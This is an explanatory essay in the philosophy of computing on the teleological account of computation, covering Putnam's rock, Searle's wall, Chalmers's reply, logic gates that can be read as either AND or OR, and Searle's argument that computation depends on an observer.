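# The Teleological Account of Computation: Design, Interpretation and Whether Natural Systems Compute

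## What it means to say that a physical thing computes

The teleological account of computation is the view in the philosophy of computing that a physical thing computes only if computing is what it is for ("teleological" comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose). When someone types 7 × 8 into the calculator on a phone, the circuits pass through a series of electrical states and 56 appears. When someone drops a stone, it passes through a series of positions and speeds, each state leading to the next just as lawfully. Almost everyone would say that the phone computed something and the stone merely fell. The account is meant to explain what the difference is, given that physics governs both in the same way.

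The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* remarks that someone who bought an ordinary rock as a computer should probably get their money back. Yet it is surprisingly hard to say what the rock lacks. The question matters because many cognitive scientists hold that thinking is a kind of computing. If rocks compute in the same sense, that theory explains much less about thinking than it seemed to.

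### Computations on paper and computations in machines

In mathematics, a computation is abstract rather than a physical event. In the 1930s Alan Turing and several other logicians worked out exact definitions of calculating by following rules. Turing's definition uses an imaginary device, now known as a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of instructions. Mathematicians can prove theorems about Turing machines without building one, including the theorem that most functions on the whole numbers cannot be computed by any Turing machine. Physical computation is what an actual device does, such as a phone running on its battery.

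The mathematical theory of computation does not specify which physical objects compute. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, compares this with number theory. A person looking at a photograph of clouds might wonder whether the number of clouds is prime. Number theory covers primes in detail, but it does not explain how to count clouds or whether they can be counted.

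So there is a gap to fill, and the usual name for what fills it is implementation: the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out. A very small example shows what the relation involves. An automaton is an abstract machine with a list of states and a rule for moving between them. Take one with just two states, 0 and 1, and the rule "switch", so that f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0. Started in 0, it runs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Now take a circuit whose voltage jumps between roughly 4 volts and roughly 7 volts at every tick of a clock. Pair all the voltages near 4 with the state 0 and all those near 7 with the state 1. A pairing rule of this kind is a mapping. Write m(p) for the abstract state that the mapping assigns to a physical state p, and p′ for the physical state one tick later. The circuit keeps step with the automaton if, for every state it passes through,

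m(p′) = f(m(p)).

In words, it makes no difference whether one lets the circuit run for a tick and then translates, or translates first and then applies the rule. Suppose the circuit sits at 4.1 volts and a tick later at 6.9. Translating the later voltage gives 1. Translating the earlier one gives 0, and the rule turns 0 into 1. The two routes agree. (The word "near" is doing some work here. A voltage can take any value in a range and the automaton has only two states, so the mapping has to lump many physical states together.)

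This test is roughly the minimum that anyone requires of an implementation, and it is easy to pass. The Encyclopedia's example is a rock warming in the sun, whose temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 are mapped to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock counts as having run the sequence 0101. Some philosophers have argued that, with enough freedom in choosing the mapping, nearly any object passes the test for nearly any computation. Much of the disagreement about physical computation is about what to add to the test.

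The rule f does not specify voltages, so the same automaton could run in brass or in water. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, meaning that the same thing can exist in many materials. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle collects examples from the literature, including cogs and levers, water flowing through a hydraulic system, pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine, and logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese. Carburettors are also multiply realizable, since they can be made of brass or steel, but they must produce a particular physical effect, a mixture of air and fuel. That is why, as Searle observes, nobody proposes to make one out of pigeons. Computing requires no particular physical effect, so any medium will do if it has enough distinguishable states and someone, or something, can arrange for them to change in the right order. This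 stronger property is called medium independence, and it means that the process can be defined without reference to the material that carries it out. It is also a large part of why it is hard to settle whether a stone computes, since there is no particular physical effect to look for.

### Computable is not the same as computing

A computer can calculate where a falling stone will be at each moment, but this does not show that the fall is itself a computation. Searle makes a similar distinction for the brain, separating the question of whether a computer could simulate its operations from the question of whether the brain is a computer. He thinks the answer to the first is obviously yes, in the sense in which a computer can simulate weather systems, the New York stock market or the pattern of airline flights over Latin America. That answer leaves the second question entirely open.

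A process is computable if a computer could work out what it will do from a description of how it starts. A process computes if it carries out a computation itself. A stone's fall is computable, and a schoolchild can calculate it, but it takes a further argument to show that the stone computed it too.

Searle makes simulation sound a little easier than it is, as if describing something precisely enough were all it took to simulate it. The Encyclopedia gives a more careful account, in which how closely a computer can approximate a physical process depends on the dynamics of that process, how much is known about them, and the time and memory available. But how well a process can be simulated doesn't affect whether it computes. A storm too chaotic to forecast for more than a few days would be no more or less a computer than one that meteorologists could predict perfectly.

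### What "function" can mean

If neither lawful change nor the possibility of being simulated makes the phone special, its purpose might. The phone's calculator is *for* calculating. Philosophers call purposes of this sort functions, which is confusing because the automaton's f was a function in the mathematical sense, and the word has three common meanings besides that one.

The plainest source of a function is a designer's intention. Wiggershaus, in *Towards a Unified Theory of Implementation*, takes the example of a coffee maker from the literature on technical artefacts. Its function is to brew coffee because people made it for that purpose. A coffee maker with a burnt-out element malfunctions, which means that it still has this function but fails to perform it.

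On the selected-effect theory, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed, a trait's function is whatever its ancestors did that led natural selection to keep it. Nobody designed the heart, but its function is to pump blood because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Noses hold up spectacles, but that is not their function, because it played no part in why people have noses. The theory seems to allow for malfunction, since a diseased heart has the same ancestry as a healthy one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) reports an objection from Paul Davies. He argues that if having the function is what makes something a heart, an organ that cannot pump is not a heart, and so cannot be a malfunctioning one. Ema Sullivan-Bissett answers by letting structure help determine what counts as a heart.

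In the remaining sense, which Robert Cummins proposed in 1975, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the larger system, as an engine's pistons contribute to a car's capacity to transport people. To identify a function, one need only know how the system works now, not its history or anyone's intentions. But this leaves no room for malfunction. A heart with a hole in its septum, the wall between its chambers, may not circulate enough blood to keep the animal alive. On Cummins's theory, that heart lacks the function of doing so rather than failing to perform it, a consequence he accepts. The theory also lets one assign functions to the parts of a disease process for their contribution to killing the patient, which some readers count in its favour and others find absurd.

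A theory of function can keep Cummins's focus on the present and still allow for malfunction if it counts only contributions to a goal as functions. *Teleological Functions* (2021) defends such a theory for both artefacts and organisms. On this theory, a part malfunctions when it does not work at the rate that the goals require under the circumstances. The theory can be applied without knowing the selection history, which is useful in neuroscience, where that history is usually unknown.

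Malfunction matters here because calculators make mistakes. Suppose the phone displays 54 for 7 × 8. Its circuits have obeyed the laws of physics, and they have correctly computed some mathematical function that gives 54 for those inputs. The answer is an error only because the phone was supposed to multiply. Miscomputation is getting a computation wrong, as opposed to correctly carrying out a different one. Making sense of it requires a teleological function, which is a function that a thing can have and fail to perform. Intended functions qualify, and so do selected effects and contributions to goals, if their defenders are right about malfunction. Mere contributions of the kind Cummins describes do not qualify.

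### The strict and the wide version

According to the teleological account, a physical system computes only if it has the teleological function of computing. Having this function is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a calculator that left the factory without its chip has the function of computing but can't compute.

In the strict version, the purpose can come only from agents who design, interpret or use the system. The phone computes because engineers built it to and people rely on its answers. A falling stone left to itself does not compute, and neither does a growing embryo. Computing is then observer-relative, just as a tree stump becomes a seat when somebody treats it as one. Searle is the main source of this idea, and *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) restates it in the phrase "always computation-for-an-observer". Horsman, Stepney, Wagner and colleagues (2013), in *When does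 a physical system compute?*, reach a related position from physics. For them, computing is a way of using a physical system through a representation that links its states to mathematical objects.

A system can be interpreted as computing without having been designed to compute. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) distinguishes devices that engineers built around a chosen way of reading off the answer from natural systems, for which a scientist must "infer or impose" one. "Infer", unlike "impose", suggests that the reading was already there to find, which a defender of the strict version has to deny.

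In the wide version, natural selection or an organism's own goals can also supply the purpose. Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to generate output strings from inputs, and evolution may have given some organs functions of that kind. A brain could then compute in the same sense as a phone, even if nobody interprets it. The stone still does not compute on this version. In a discussion titled *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Piccinini argues that fundamental physical processes perform no teleological functions and so do not compute, though they may do so in some weaker sense. Whether the embryo computes becomes an open question, and the answer depends on whether anything in it evolved to compute.

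Defenders of the two versions use their shared requirement for different purposes. Searle appeals to observers to show that nobody could *discover* that the brain is a computer, while Piccinini appeals to function so that such a discovery is possible.

"Teleological account" names a family of views, many of whose proponents do not use the term. Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, writes of a "teleomechanistic view", which he attributes to Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski, among others. Wiggershaus prefers "agential" for theories built on use. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* uses the term "wide teleofunctional strategy", where "wide" means that features outside the system help determine what it computes. This sense is unrelated to the wide version discussed here. Coelho Mollo, in *Against computational perspectivalism*,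 describes a related position on which computing depends on the explanatory perspective that observers take. That sounds like the strict version, but Joe Dewhurst, one of the position's two main defenders, does not use teleology at all.

### The rival accounts

On the simple mapping account, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, implementing a computation is just passing the test from the two-state automaton example, and the warming rock passes. Causal-structure accounts, of which David Chalmers's is the best known, also require the mapping to follow the causal relations inside the system, including what would have happened from other starting states. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) is a recent statement of this approach that treats implementation as a fact about the system's own organisation and interpretation as a separate matter. On the mechanistic account, a computer is a system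 of organised parts whose function is to process medium-independent states according to a rule. Piccinini takes "function" teleologically, so this account is more the best-developed form of the wide version than a rival to it. On semantic accounts, computing is processing representations, so a system whose states represent nothing does not compute. Shagrir (2022) defends a semantic account in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. He agrees with Piccinini that medium independence is not enough for computing but doubts that teleological function is the missing element.

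Pancomputationalism is the claim that every physical process computes. Kersten (2026), in a review of Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation*, lists the three forms they argue against. In the unlimited form, every physical system performs every computation. In the limited form, every system performs at least one, so a phone and a stone both compute and differ only in which computations they perform. In the ontic form, the universe itself is a digital or quantum computer. Horsman and colleagues dismiss the claim that "everything is computation" as either false or trivial.

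There may also be no need to draw a line between phone and stone. Curtis-Trudel, in *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, points out that the same pile of cardboard is one deck and fifty-two cards, and that nobody thinks this makes counting trivial, because the question being asked determines which number is wanted. Scientists might likewise choose whichever computational description suits their purposes, without deciding which systems "really" compute. Anderson and Piccinini reply that scientists sometimes use the computations a system performs to explain what it does, not just to describe it, and that a good computational model of a system is not by itself a reason to think the system computes.

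## Why physical states alone may not fix what is computed

The argument for including purpose in the definition of computing starts from two worries about mapping physical states to computational ones. The first is that such mappings are too easy to find, so that a rock can match almost any computation. The second is that a good mapping may have an equally good rival, so that a single electronic component computes two different functions at once. Both worries lead people to say that physics alone does not determine what a thing computes, but the replies that address the first do very little to address the second.

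### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument that mappings are too easy to find. Chalmers goes through the argument step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

A rock's exact physical condition keeps changing as its atoms jiggle and its surface warms and cools. Over four minutes, we can call the whole range of conditions it passes through in the first minute s1, the range in the second minute s2, and so on up to s4. The switching automaton from the earlier example has two states, which we can call A and B, and it runs A, B, A, B. We can then define a mapping m under which the rock counts as being in A whenever it is in "s1 or s3", and in B whenever it is in "s2 or s4".

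| Minute | Rock | Grouped as | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | "s1 or s3" | A |
| 2 | s2 | "s2 or s4" | B |
| 3 | s3 | "s1 or s3" | A |
| 4 | s4 | "s2 or s4" | B |

The rock now passes the test for implementation, m(p′) = f(m(p)), at every step. In the step from s1 to s2, for example, m(s2) and f(A) are both B, and the equation also holds for the later steps.

The earlier example required the rock's temperature to rise steadily, but Putnam's argument requires only that the rock is never in exactly the same total condition twice. If s3 were the same condition as s1, the mapping would have to send both to the same automaton state, and the rock could not be mapped to some automata. As long as the conditions all differ, the rock can be mapped to any sequence of automaton states. To have the rock run an automaton with the sequence P, Q, R, R, we map s1 to P, s2 to Q, and both s3 and s4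 to R. The method is always to work out what the automaton does and then label each stretch of the rock's history to match.

Putnam thinks that conditions never repeat because electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks reach every ordinary object. Chalmers is not sure that this holds everywhere, since the signals might cancel out. He does not pursue this doubt, because Putnam's result would be startling even if it applied only to objects whose conditions never repeat.

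Shagrir points out an absurd consequence of Putnam's claim that any rock runs every computation. Computer scientists work hard to find faster ways of solving problems, such as placing n queens on an n × n chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. If Putnam is right, this work is unnecessary, because any rock already runs both the slow method and the fast one. Putnam himself was arguing against the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right computation. If a rock runs every computation, that theory implies that the rock has a mind.

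### Searle's wall and Copeland's proof

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program, but he proved neither claim. He then argued for a further claim, that observers assign computations to physical things.

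Copeland (1996), in *What is computation?*, proved a result he called Searle's Theorem. His proof uses a labelling scheme, which picks out certain parts of an object and specifies what label each part bears at each moment. According to the theorem, given a full specification of a computer and a program for it, any object with enough distinguishable parts has a labelling scheme that makes the specification true of that object.

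Scheutz (1998), in *Do Walls Compute After All?*, describes how this works for the wall. Someone runs WordStar on a real computer and records the contents of every register (a small store for a single item of data) at each step. They then divide a stretch of the wall's history into the same number of intervals. For each interval, they choose a part of the wall to stand for each register and label it with the register's contents at that step. Shagrir notes that the proof lets a register occupy different parts of the wall at different times. The labelled wall then matches the record throughout, but all the word processing happened in the computer, and the wall only provided enough separate parts to carry the labels.

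### Newman's objection to Russell

Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, reports that Copeland called his own theorem essentially an old objection in new notation. Newman (1928) had raised that objection in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* against Bertrand Russell, who held that people can know only the structure of the unperceived world.

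Two collections have the same structure if one can pair off their members so that related members of one always go with related members of the other. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other, and a sheet of paper with a dot for each person and a line joining each pair of acquaintances. Any collection with the right number of members has some relation with whatever structure one likes, since one can define a relation by listing the pairs that count as related. So anyone who learns that the world has a certain structure under some relation or other learns only how many things it contains. Copeland's theorem is very close to this result, with parts of a wall in place of the things in the world and the structure of a program in place of the world's structure.

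Newman anticipated the objection that such relations are artificial. Suppose someone has named four objects a, α, β and γ, and a relation holds between a and each of the other three but between no other pair. The relation looks fictitious if it is defined only by listing those pairs, but "have names from different alphabets" picks out the same pairs without a list. Newman also thought we couldn't solve the problem by requiring the relation to be important, because there is no possible criterion of importance for relations when we know only which things they connect.

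Banning states like "s1 or s3" raises a similar problem. Such states look gerrymandered, meaning that their conditions are grouped only to get the desired result. But the two-voltage circuit in the earlier example also groups physical states, and it is hard to say exactly why grouping all the voltages near 4 seems natural while grouping the first minute with the third does not. Chalmers does not pursue this objection, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Shagrir counts Scheutz and Peter Godfrey-Smith among those who do restrict the grouping of physical states, and Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, proposes a limit on which physical states can implement the same computational state.

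Newman's own solution is more promising. He thought that a statement about structure can be informative if it concerns "a given, definite, relation", and that Russell therefore had to say which relation he meant. Wiggershaus points out that for a physical system one has to specify the objects as well as how they are related. For rocks and computers, the obvious relation is causation. Each state of the rock would then have to cause the next, rather than merely precede it.

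### What the replies do to the rock

Copeland rejects the claim that walls run word processors, and he finds three faults in his own construction. The labels have to be made up after the event from the record of a real computer. They cover only the period in that record. They also don't specify what the wall would have done if the typist had pressed a different key. He therefore requires an "honest" model, in which the labels are not made up after the event and the right counterfactuals hold. Counterfactuals are claims about what would have happened if things had been different.

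Chalmers develops the point about counterfactuals. If a cloud had covered the sun in the third minute, the rock might have gone from s2 into a condition that is not on Putnam's list, so the step from B to A was not reliable. The list also omits states that never came up. Suppose the automaton's rule also takes C to D and D to C. The rock ran only through A and B, and nothing about it settles what it would have done in C. Putnam has matched the rock to a trace, the sequence of states in one particular run, but an automaton also includes transitions that did not occur in that run.

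Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument. Suppose that the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that goes reliably through a series of different states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays at whatever setting it has. Marks on the surface can serve as the dial. Let the clock's states stand for A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and for C, D, C, D when it is at 2. The dial was actually at 1, but if it had been at 2, the rock would have gone through the other sequence, so the counterfactuals are now true. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton of this kind.

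So counterfactuals alone do not rule out the rock as an implementation. Chalmers thinks this is because the automata are too simple. They take no input, so each state has exactly one successor, and the whole machine consists of one or a few lines of states, each ending in a loop. Once there are inputs, the same state can lead to different successors, and a clock that ticks on regardless of what happens to it will not match the automaton's transitions.

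Even then, Chalmers shows that a device that outputs 0 for every input, if given a dial and a memory that records every input, implements a program that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. The memory enters a different state for every sequence of inputs, so there are plenty of states to label as stages of the test.

Chalmers's last step is to account for a computer's parts. A computer's state is a combination of the states of thousands of separate components, each of which depends on some of the others. He therefore defines a combinatorial state automaton, whose states are lists of part-states, and requires each item on the list to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. This requirement is much harder to satisfy trivially, because each part can occur in combination with many different states of the other parts and has to behave correctly in all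 of them. The only general way around this is for every part to store the whole history of every part. With three parts, the stored history triples in length at each step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original length, which is more than any rock or wall can store.

Chalmers admits that it is still logically possible for those absurdly large record-keeping systems to satisfy his definition. He also admits that the definition seems to exclude some ordinary computers, because their virtual memory moves data around as space becomes free.

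Scheutz argues that Copeland's two conditions for honesty still allow walls to compute, if one treats physical conditions at the wall's surface as inputs and those inside it as states. He concludes that nobody has yet found an adequate notion of implementation. But his proof uses automata with no separate parts, so it does not address Chalmers's final requirement. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) replies to Chalmers by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of a program's run. Chalmers could accept this without giving up much. He says that a videotape of someone's life might also go through the right sequence, but it would not be a cognitive system, because it could not have gone any other way.

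Schweizer makes the opposite objection, that requiring the right causes is too strict. Someone can carry out a Turing machine's instructions with pencil and paper, sketching the tape at each step. The sketches form a correct computation, yet no sketch causes the next one, because the person draws them all. Schweizer therefore keeps the simple mapping account and accepts that it attributes computation very liberally. A defender of Chalmers can answer that the computing system is the person together with the paper, and that this person would have drawn something else if the instructions had been different. Schweizer doubts that the causes inside a person would mirror the Turing machine's rules, and nobody can yet describe those causes well enough to check. *Computation in Context* (2024) notes that the simple mapping account has attractions, including how easily it fits many kinds of computational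 model, but reports that it is widely thought to be untenable.

These replies are enough to stop the rock from running WordStar, but they still allow it to implement something. Chalmers accepts that every object implements a trivial automaton with a single state. Shagrir calls this weak triviality, as opposed to strong triviality, on which everything implements everything, and he thinks Chalmers has largely avoided the strong kind. He also thinks that rocks, stomachs and hurricanes can implement some formalism without computing, so computing must require something more. Purpose is one candidate, but Putnam's rock is no particular reason to choose it, because appealing to causes and separate parts was enough to remove the absurdity.

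### One gate, two functions

A logic gate is a small circuit. Suppose one has two inputs and one output, each at either a high or a low voltage, and the output is high only when both inputs are high. The voltages are not 1s or 0s in themselves, so someone who wants to use the gate for logic has to decide which voltage represents 1 and which represents 0.

| Voltages: inputs → output | Reading with high = 1, low = 0 | Reading with high = 0, low = 1 |
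|---|---|---|
| low, low → low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high → low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low → low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high → high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In the middle column the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the truth table for AND. In the right-hand column the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, which is the truth table for OR. Algebra gives the same result. If the inputs are x and y, AND is their product, xy. Swapping the labels replaces each value x with 1 − x, on the output as well as the inputs, so the function becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), or x + y − xy, which is OR. Engineers use both labeling conventions and call them positive and negative logic.

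The physicist Jochen Szangolies makes the same point with arithmetic. He imagines a box with two pairs of switches and a row of three lamps. If a switch that is up or a lamp that is on stands for 1, and each group is read from left to right as a binary number, the box adds. For example, when both pairs of switches are set to down-up (01, or 1), the lamps show off-on-off (010, or 2). But one could also let up and on stand for 0, or keep the original labels and read each group from right to left.

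| Switches | Lamps | Up/on = 1 | Up/on = 0 | Up/on = 1, read right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down-down, down-down | off-off-off | 0, 0 → 0 | 3, 3 → 7 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| down-up, down-up | off-on-off | 1, 1 → 2 | 2, 2 → 5 | 2, 2 → 2 |
| down-up, up-down | off-on-on | 1, 2 → 3 | 2, 1 → 4 | 2, 1 → 6 |
| up-up, up-up | on-on-off | 3, 3 → 6 | 0, 0 → 1 | 3, 3 → 3 |

If we swap the 1s and 0s, the box computes x + y + 1. If we read the digits from right to left, it computes a function with no common name, which gives 2 for the inputs 2 and 2, and 6 for the inputs 2 and 1. Looking inside the box doesn't settle which function it computes, because it can be built from a handful of logic gates, and each gate can be relabelled in the same way.

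### Why the choice survives the replies

The restrictions that dealt with the rock do not rule out either reading of the gate. Chalmers requires the mapping to hold for states that did not occur, and both readings cover all four combinations of inputs, including any that never occur. He also requires separate parts to correspond to separate regions, and both readings assign the two inputs and the output to the same three wires. A ban on gerrymandered states does not exclude either reading, since both group the voltages in the same natural way, into high and low. Both also meet Copeland's honesty condition, because an engineer can adopt either convention before switching on the power, and each supports the right counterfactuals.

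This would not trouble Chalmers, who grants that computation depends on observers in a weak sense, since most systems implement more than one automaton and people choose which to talk about. His examples include a computer that runs several programs at once. On his view, whether a system implements a given automaton is still an objective matter, and the gate implements both. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, argues that multiple implementation goes much further, because theories like Chalmers's allow a single system to implement different *complex* automata at the same time.

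Saying that the gate computes both AND and OR is consistent, but it does not always answer the question. A computer running two programs can give its user both results, but the gate gives only one output, and a technician who mistakes an OR gate for an AND gate will read a 1 as a 0 and get the wrong result. The physical facts about the gate do not determine which function it computes in a particular machine, though the machine's design might, or the way its users encode inputs and decode outputs.

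A different reply is that the gate has one objective structure, and AND and OR are just two labels for it. On the mechanistic account, as Dewhurst explains it, two digits are of the same type if any given processor treats them alike, and a processor's type depends on how it interacts with digits. The digits don't have to represent anything, and nobody has to call them 1 and 0. On this view, the gate's structure is fully described by saying that it outputs a high when both inputs are high and a low otherwise, and whether we call it an AND gate or an OR gate depends only on how we label the highs and lows.

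This is a good reply, and it undercuts the idea that the gate's behaviour is up to the observer. But it is hard to decide when two structures are the same. A second gate gives a high output when at least one input is high, and engineers who let high stand for 0 use it for AND. If it matters which voltage plays which role, the two gates have different structures, and two calculators built on opposite conventions would perform different computations even if they always gave the same answers. If it does not matter, the two gates have the same structure, and there is no computational difference between AND and OR.

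Philosophers who share the mechanistic approach disagree about related cases. Coelho Mollo argues that what a system computes depends on its degrees of freedom, the ways its components can vary, so two devices can perform identical computations if they vary in relevantly similar ways. He notes that Dewhurst and Sabrina Haimovici have both questioned this.

The structural reply also leaves open which structures are computations. A falling stone has an objective structure too, so if having one were enough, everything would compute its own behaviour. The structure of Szangolies's box also doesn't settle whether it adds, because that depends on whether a lit lamp is read as 1 or 0. A designer can settle this by writing "on = 1" in the manual, but it is much less clear what could settle it for a nerve cell that fires only when two others do.

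## Searle's argument that computation is assigned by observers

Searle would answer that nothing about the nerve cell could settle what it computes, or whether it computes at all. He argued this in his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, published as *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* The address argued against cognitivism, his name for the view that the brain is a digital computer. Ten years earlier, his Chinese Room argument had held that someone could follow a program for understanding Chinese without understanding any Chinese. That argument assumed that computers at least manipulate symbols, an assumption Searle called a mistake in the 1990 address.

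### The steps of the argument

The argument depends on the idea of syntax, which here covers which symbols there are and how the rules allow them to change, but not what they mean.

1. To compute is to manipulate symbols according to syntactic rules, as a Turing machine does.
2. Physics does not define what a symbol is, or when two things count as the same symbol. Someone who opens up a computer finds voltages, not 0s and 1s.
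3. Something is therefore a symbol only relative to someone who treats it or uses it as one.
4. A physical state is therefore computational only relative to such a person.
5. So nobody could discover that a brain, or anything else, is a computer by its own nature, although anyone can choose to interpret it as one.

Searle thinks the question "Is the brain a computer?" has no more of a clear sense than "Is the brain an abacus?" or "Is it a book?", so he does not conclude that the brain is not a computer.

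Thompson (1997), in *Symbol Grounding*, sets out the argument in much the same way but objects to the first step. Leading cognitivists such as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn hold that computing requires symbols with meanings, so they do not define it by syntax alone. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help the cognitivists much, because a symbol with a meaning still has to be a symbol. The move from step 2 to step 3 is more doubtful, because on the mechanistic account processors, not people, sort digits into types.

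### Why repairing the wall does not help

Searle thought a better definition of computation would probably exclude the wall that runs WordStar, perhaps by requiring the right causal relations between the program's states, or a mechanism that people can program and control. But he thought his argument would still hold, because such requirements only narrow down which objects people can treat as computers, and someone still has to treat them that way.

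Searle compares this with chairs. An explorer might find a rock with exactly the shape of a chair, but it would function as a chair only if some agent used it or regarded it as one. Similarly, Searle allows that scientists might find a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a run of the text editor vi, but the claim that his brain was running vi would go beyond that discovery.

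The voltages in the gate that computes either AND or OR don't determine which function it computes, since both readings remain possible after every repair. This seems to support Searle, but he concludes that the voltages also don't determine whether the gate computes at all. One can accept the first claim without the second, as Chalmers does.

Searle contrasts computing with processes that scientists discovered, such as hearts pumping blood and green leaves photosynthesising, which happen whatever anyone calls them. He says that carburettors are also defined by their physical effects, whereas computers are defined by an assignment of 0s and 1s. He takes people's ability to build computers out of almost anything as a sign that computing depends on an outside interpretation. This is weak evidence, because waves can also travel through water, air or steel, and they don't depend on anyone's interpretation.

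Searle also compares the visual system to a nail. Vision scientists ask how the visual system uses the size of an object's image on the retina to compute the object's distance. Searle says one could equally ask how a nail uses the force of the hammer and the density of the wood to compute how far it will travel into a board. He answers that neither computes anything, though it may be useful to describe them as if they did.

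The nail example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a process computes whenever a formula predicts its outcome, but it does not show that eyes and brains are like nails. A defender of the wide version will say that visual systems evolved to provide information about distance, while nails did not evolve to do anything. Searle needs a separate argument to answer this. Bolender, in *Real Algorithms*, quotes him as claiming that even the heart's function depends on what people value. If people thought that the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, then the heart's function would be to thump, and noisier hearts would be better. On Searle's view, it is a plain fact that the heart pumps blood, but not that pumping blood is its function. The argument from syntax therefore defeats the wide version only if this claim about functions is true.

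### The reader inside the head

If symbols need an interpreter, a cognitivist might look for one inside the brain. Searle calls this the homunculus fallacy, after the Latin for "little man". The vision scientist David Marr described seeing as turning a two-dimensional array on the retina into a three-dimensional description of the world. Searle asks who reads the description. If there is a reader in the head, the cognitivist then has to explain how that reader understands it.

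The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed solving this problem by replacing the clever homunculus with a team of stupider ones. Searle illustrates the proposal with a computer that multiplies 6 by 8. The homunculus at the top knows how to multiply. Below it are homunculi that can't multiply but can get 48 by adding 6 to itself seven times. Others can't add but can convert the numbers into binary, and still others know only how to operate on binary symbols. At the bottom are homunculi that only print a zero or erase a one. A simple switch can do that, so no homunculus seems to be left.

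Searle replies that even a simple switch leaves one homunculus, because somebody has to interpret its two positions as zero and one. The user does this for an ordinary computer, but he argues that the brain has no user to do it.

Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, objects that Searle misdescribes his opponents as believing that only the bottom level really exists and that the multiplying is "as if". On the usual cognitivist view, the higher levels are just as real as the lower ones they depend on. Endicott quotes John Haugeland, whom Searle cites, as holding that the level people care about may have nothing to do with bits or numbers. Endicott is right about the cognitivists, but this doesn't answer Searle's question about the bottom level. Dennett's method explains how unintelligent parts can add up to something intelligent, but it was never meant to explain what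 makes a voltage a symbol.

Several philosophers returned to Searle's argument at the 2014 meeting of AISB, a British society for research on artificial intelligence. One of them, Marcin Schroeder, accepts the homunculus objection but argues that an interpreter is necessary only for the input and the output, not while the machine is running. Suppose a Turing machine halts with 1, 0, 0 on its tape. Nothing in the machine combines these digits into a number, and whether they mean four (in binary) or one hundred (in decimal) depends on the person reading them. Schroeder also thinks that a non-human component might do this interpreting. If he is right, the need for a human reader is a limitation of present machines rather than part of what computing is.

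### The person who follows the rules

Searle makes an exception for a person who consciously follows the steps of long division. He accepts that the program really is there and that following it explains why the person gets the answer. In his view, a machine that does the same division only behaves *as if* it were following rules.

Step 4 therefore needs a qualification, because people can interpret symbols themselves and so compute without an outside observer. Thompson points out that if one adds Searle's view that every mental state must be at least potentially conscious, then physical things have syntax only in relation to conscious agents. Searle does not quite spell this out, and it makes computation depend heavily on consciousness. A practised bookkeeper may carry and borrow digits while thinking about lunch, and it would be odd to say that she has stopped calculating. Searle could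 answer that she can still bring the rules to mind, but then he has to explain why this ability matters so much when she isn't using it.

The exception also affects his account of explanation. People often explain what a machine does by naming its program, as when they say that a key had a certain effect because the machine was running the text editor vi and not emacs. Searle thinks these explanations work by referring indirectly to the intentions of whoever programmed the machine. He compares them to saying that a book opens with a remark about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*. Nobody programmed the brain, so he thinks naming a program cannot explain what the brain does.

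Endicott credits an anonymous referee with a distinction that cognitivists could use to give a different explanation. A machine's states may match the structure of many programs, which gives it the *capacity* to implement them all, but it actually implements only the program whose stored copy interacts causally with the device. This explains quite well, without mentioning anyone's intentions, why the machine is running vi and not emacs. It is less useful for a single logic gate, which has no stored program, and it would apply to a brain only if the brain contained a stored program.

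### Whether "not part of physics" means "up to us"

Endicott also complains that Searle has "an exasperating proliferation of meanings" for the word "intrinsic". Sometimes Searle counts a property as intrinsic to physics if the physical facts determine it, and sometimes only if it can be defined in physical terms. Most often he uses the word to mean real, as opposed to "as if" or observer-relative. Step 2 of the argument concerns definitions, but the conclusion concerns what is real, and many real things have no definition in physical terms. Schroeder gives the example of natural selection, which is not part of physics but happens without anyone's involvement.

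White, in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, suggests what went wrong. One description of a wall might pick out the parts and causal relations that match WordStar, and another those that match a chess program. Both describe the same wall, but the first implies only that it runs WordStar, and the second only that it runs chess. Philosophers call such contexts intensional, meaning that it matters which of several correct descriptions one uses. White borrows an example from Aristotle, in which a doctor who builds a house does so as a builder and not as a doctor, whether or not anyone is watching.

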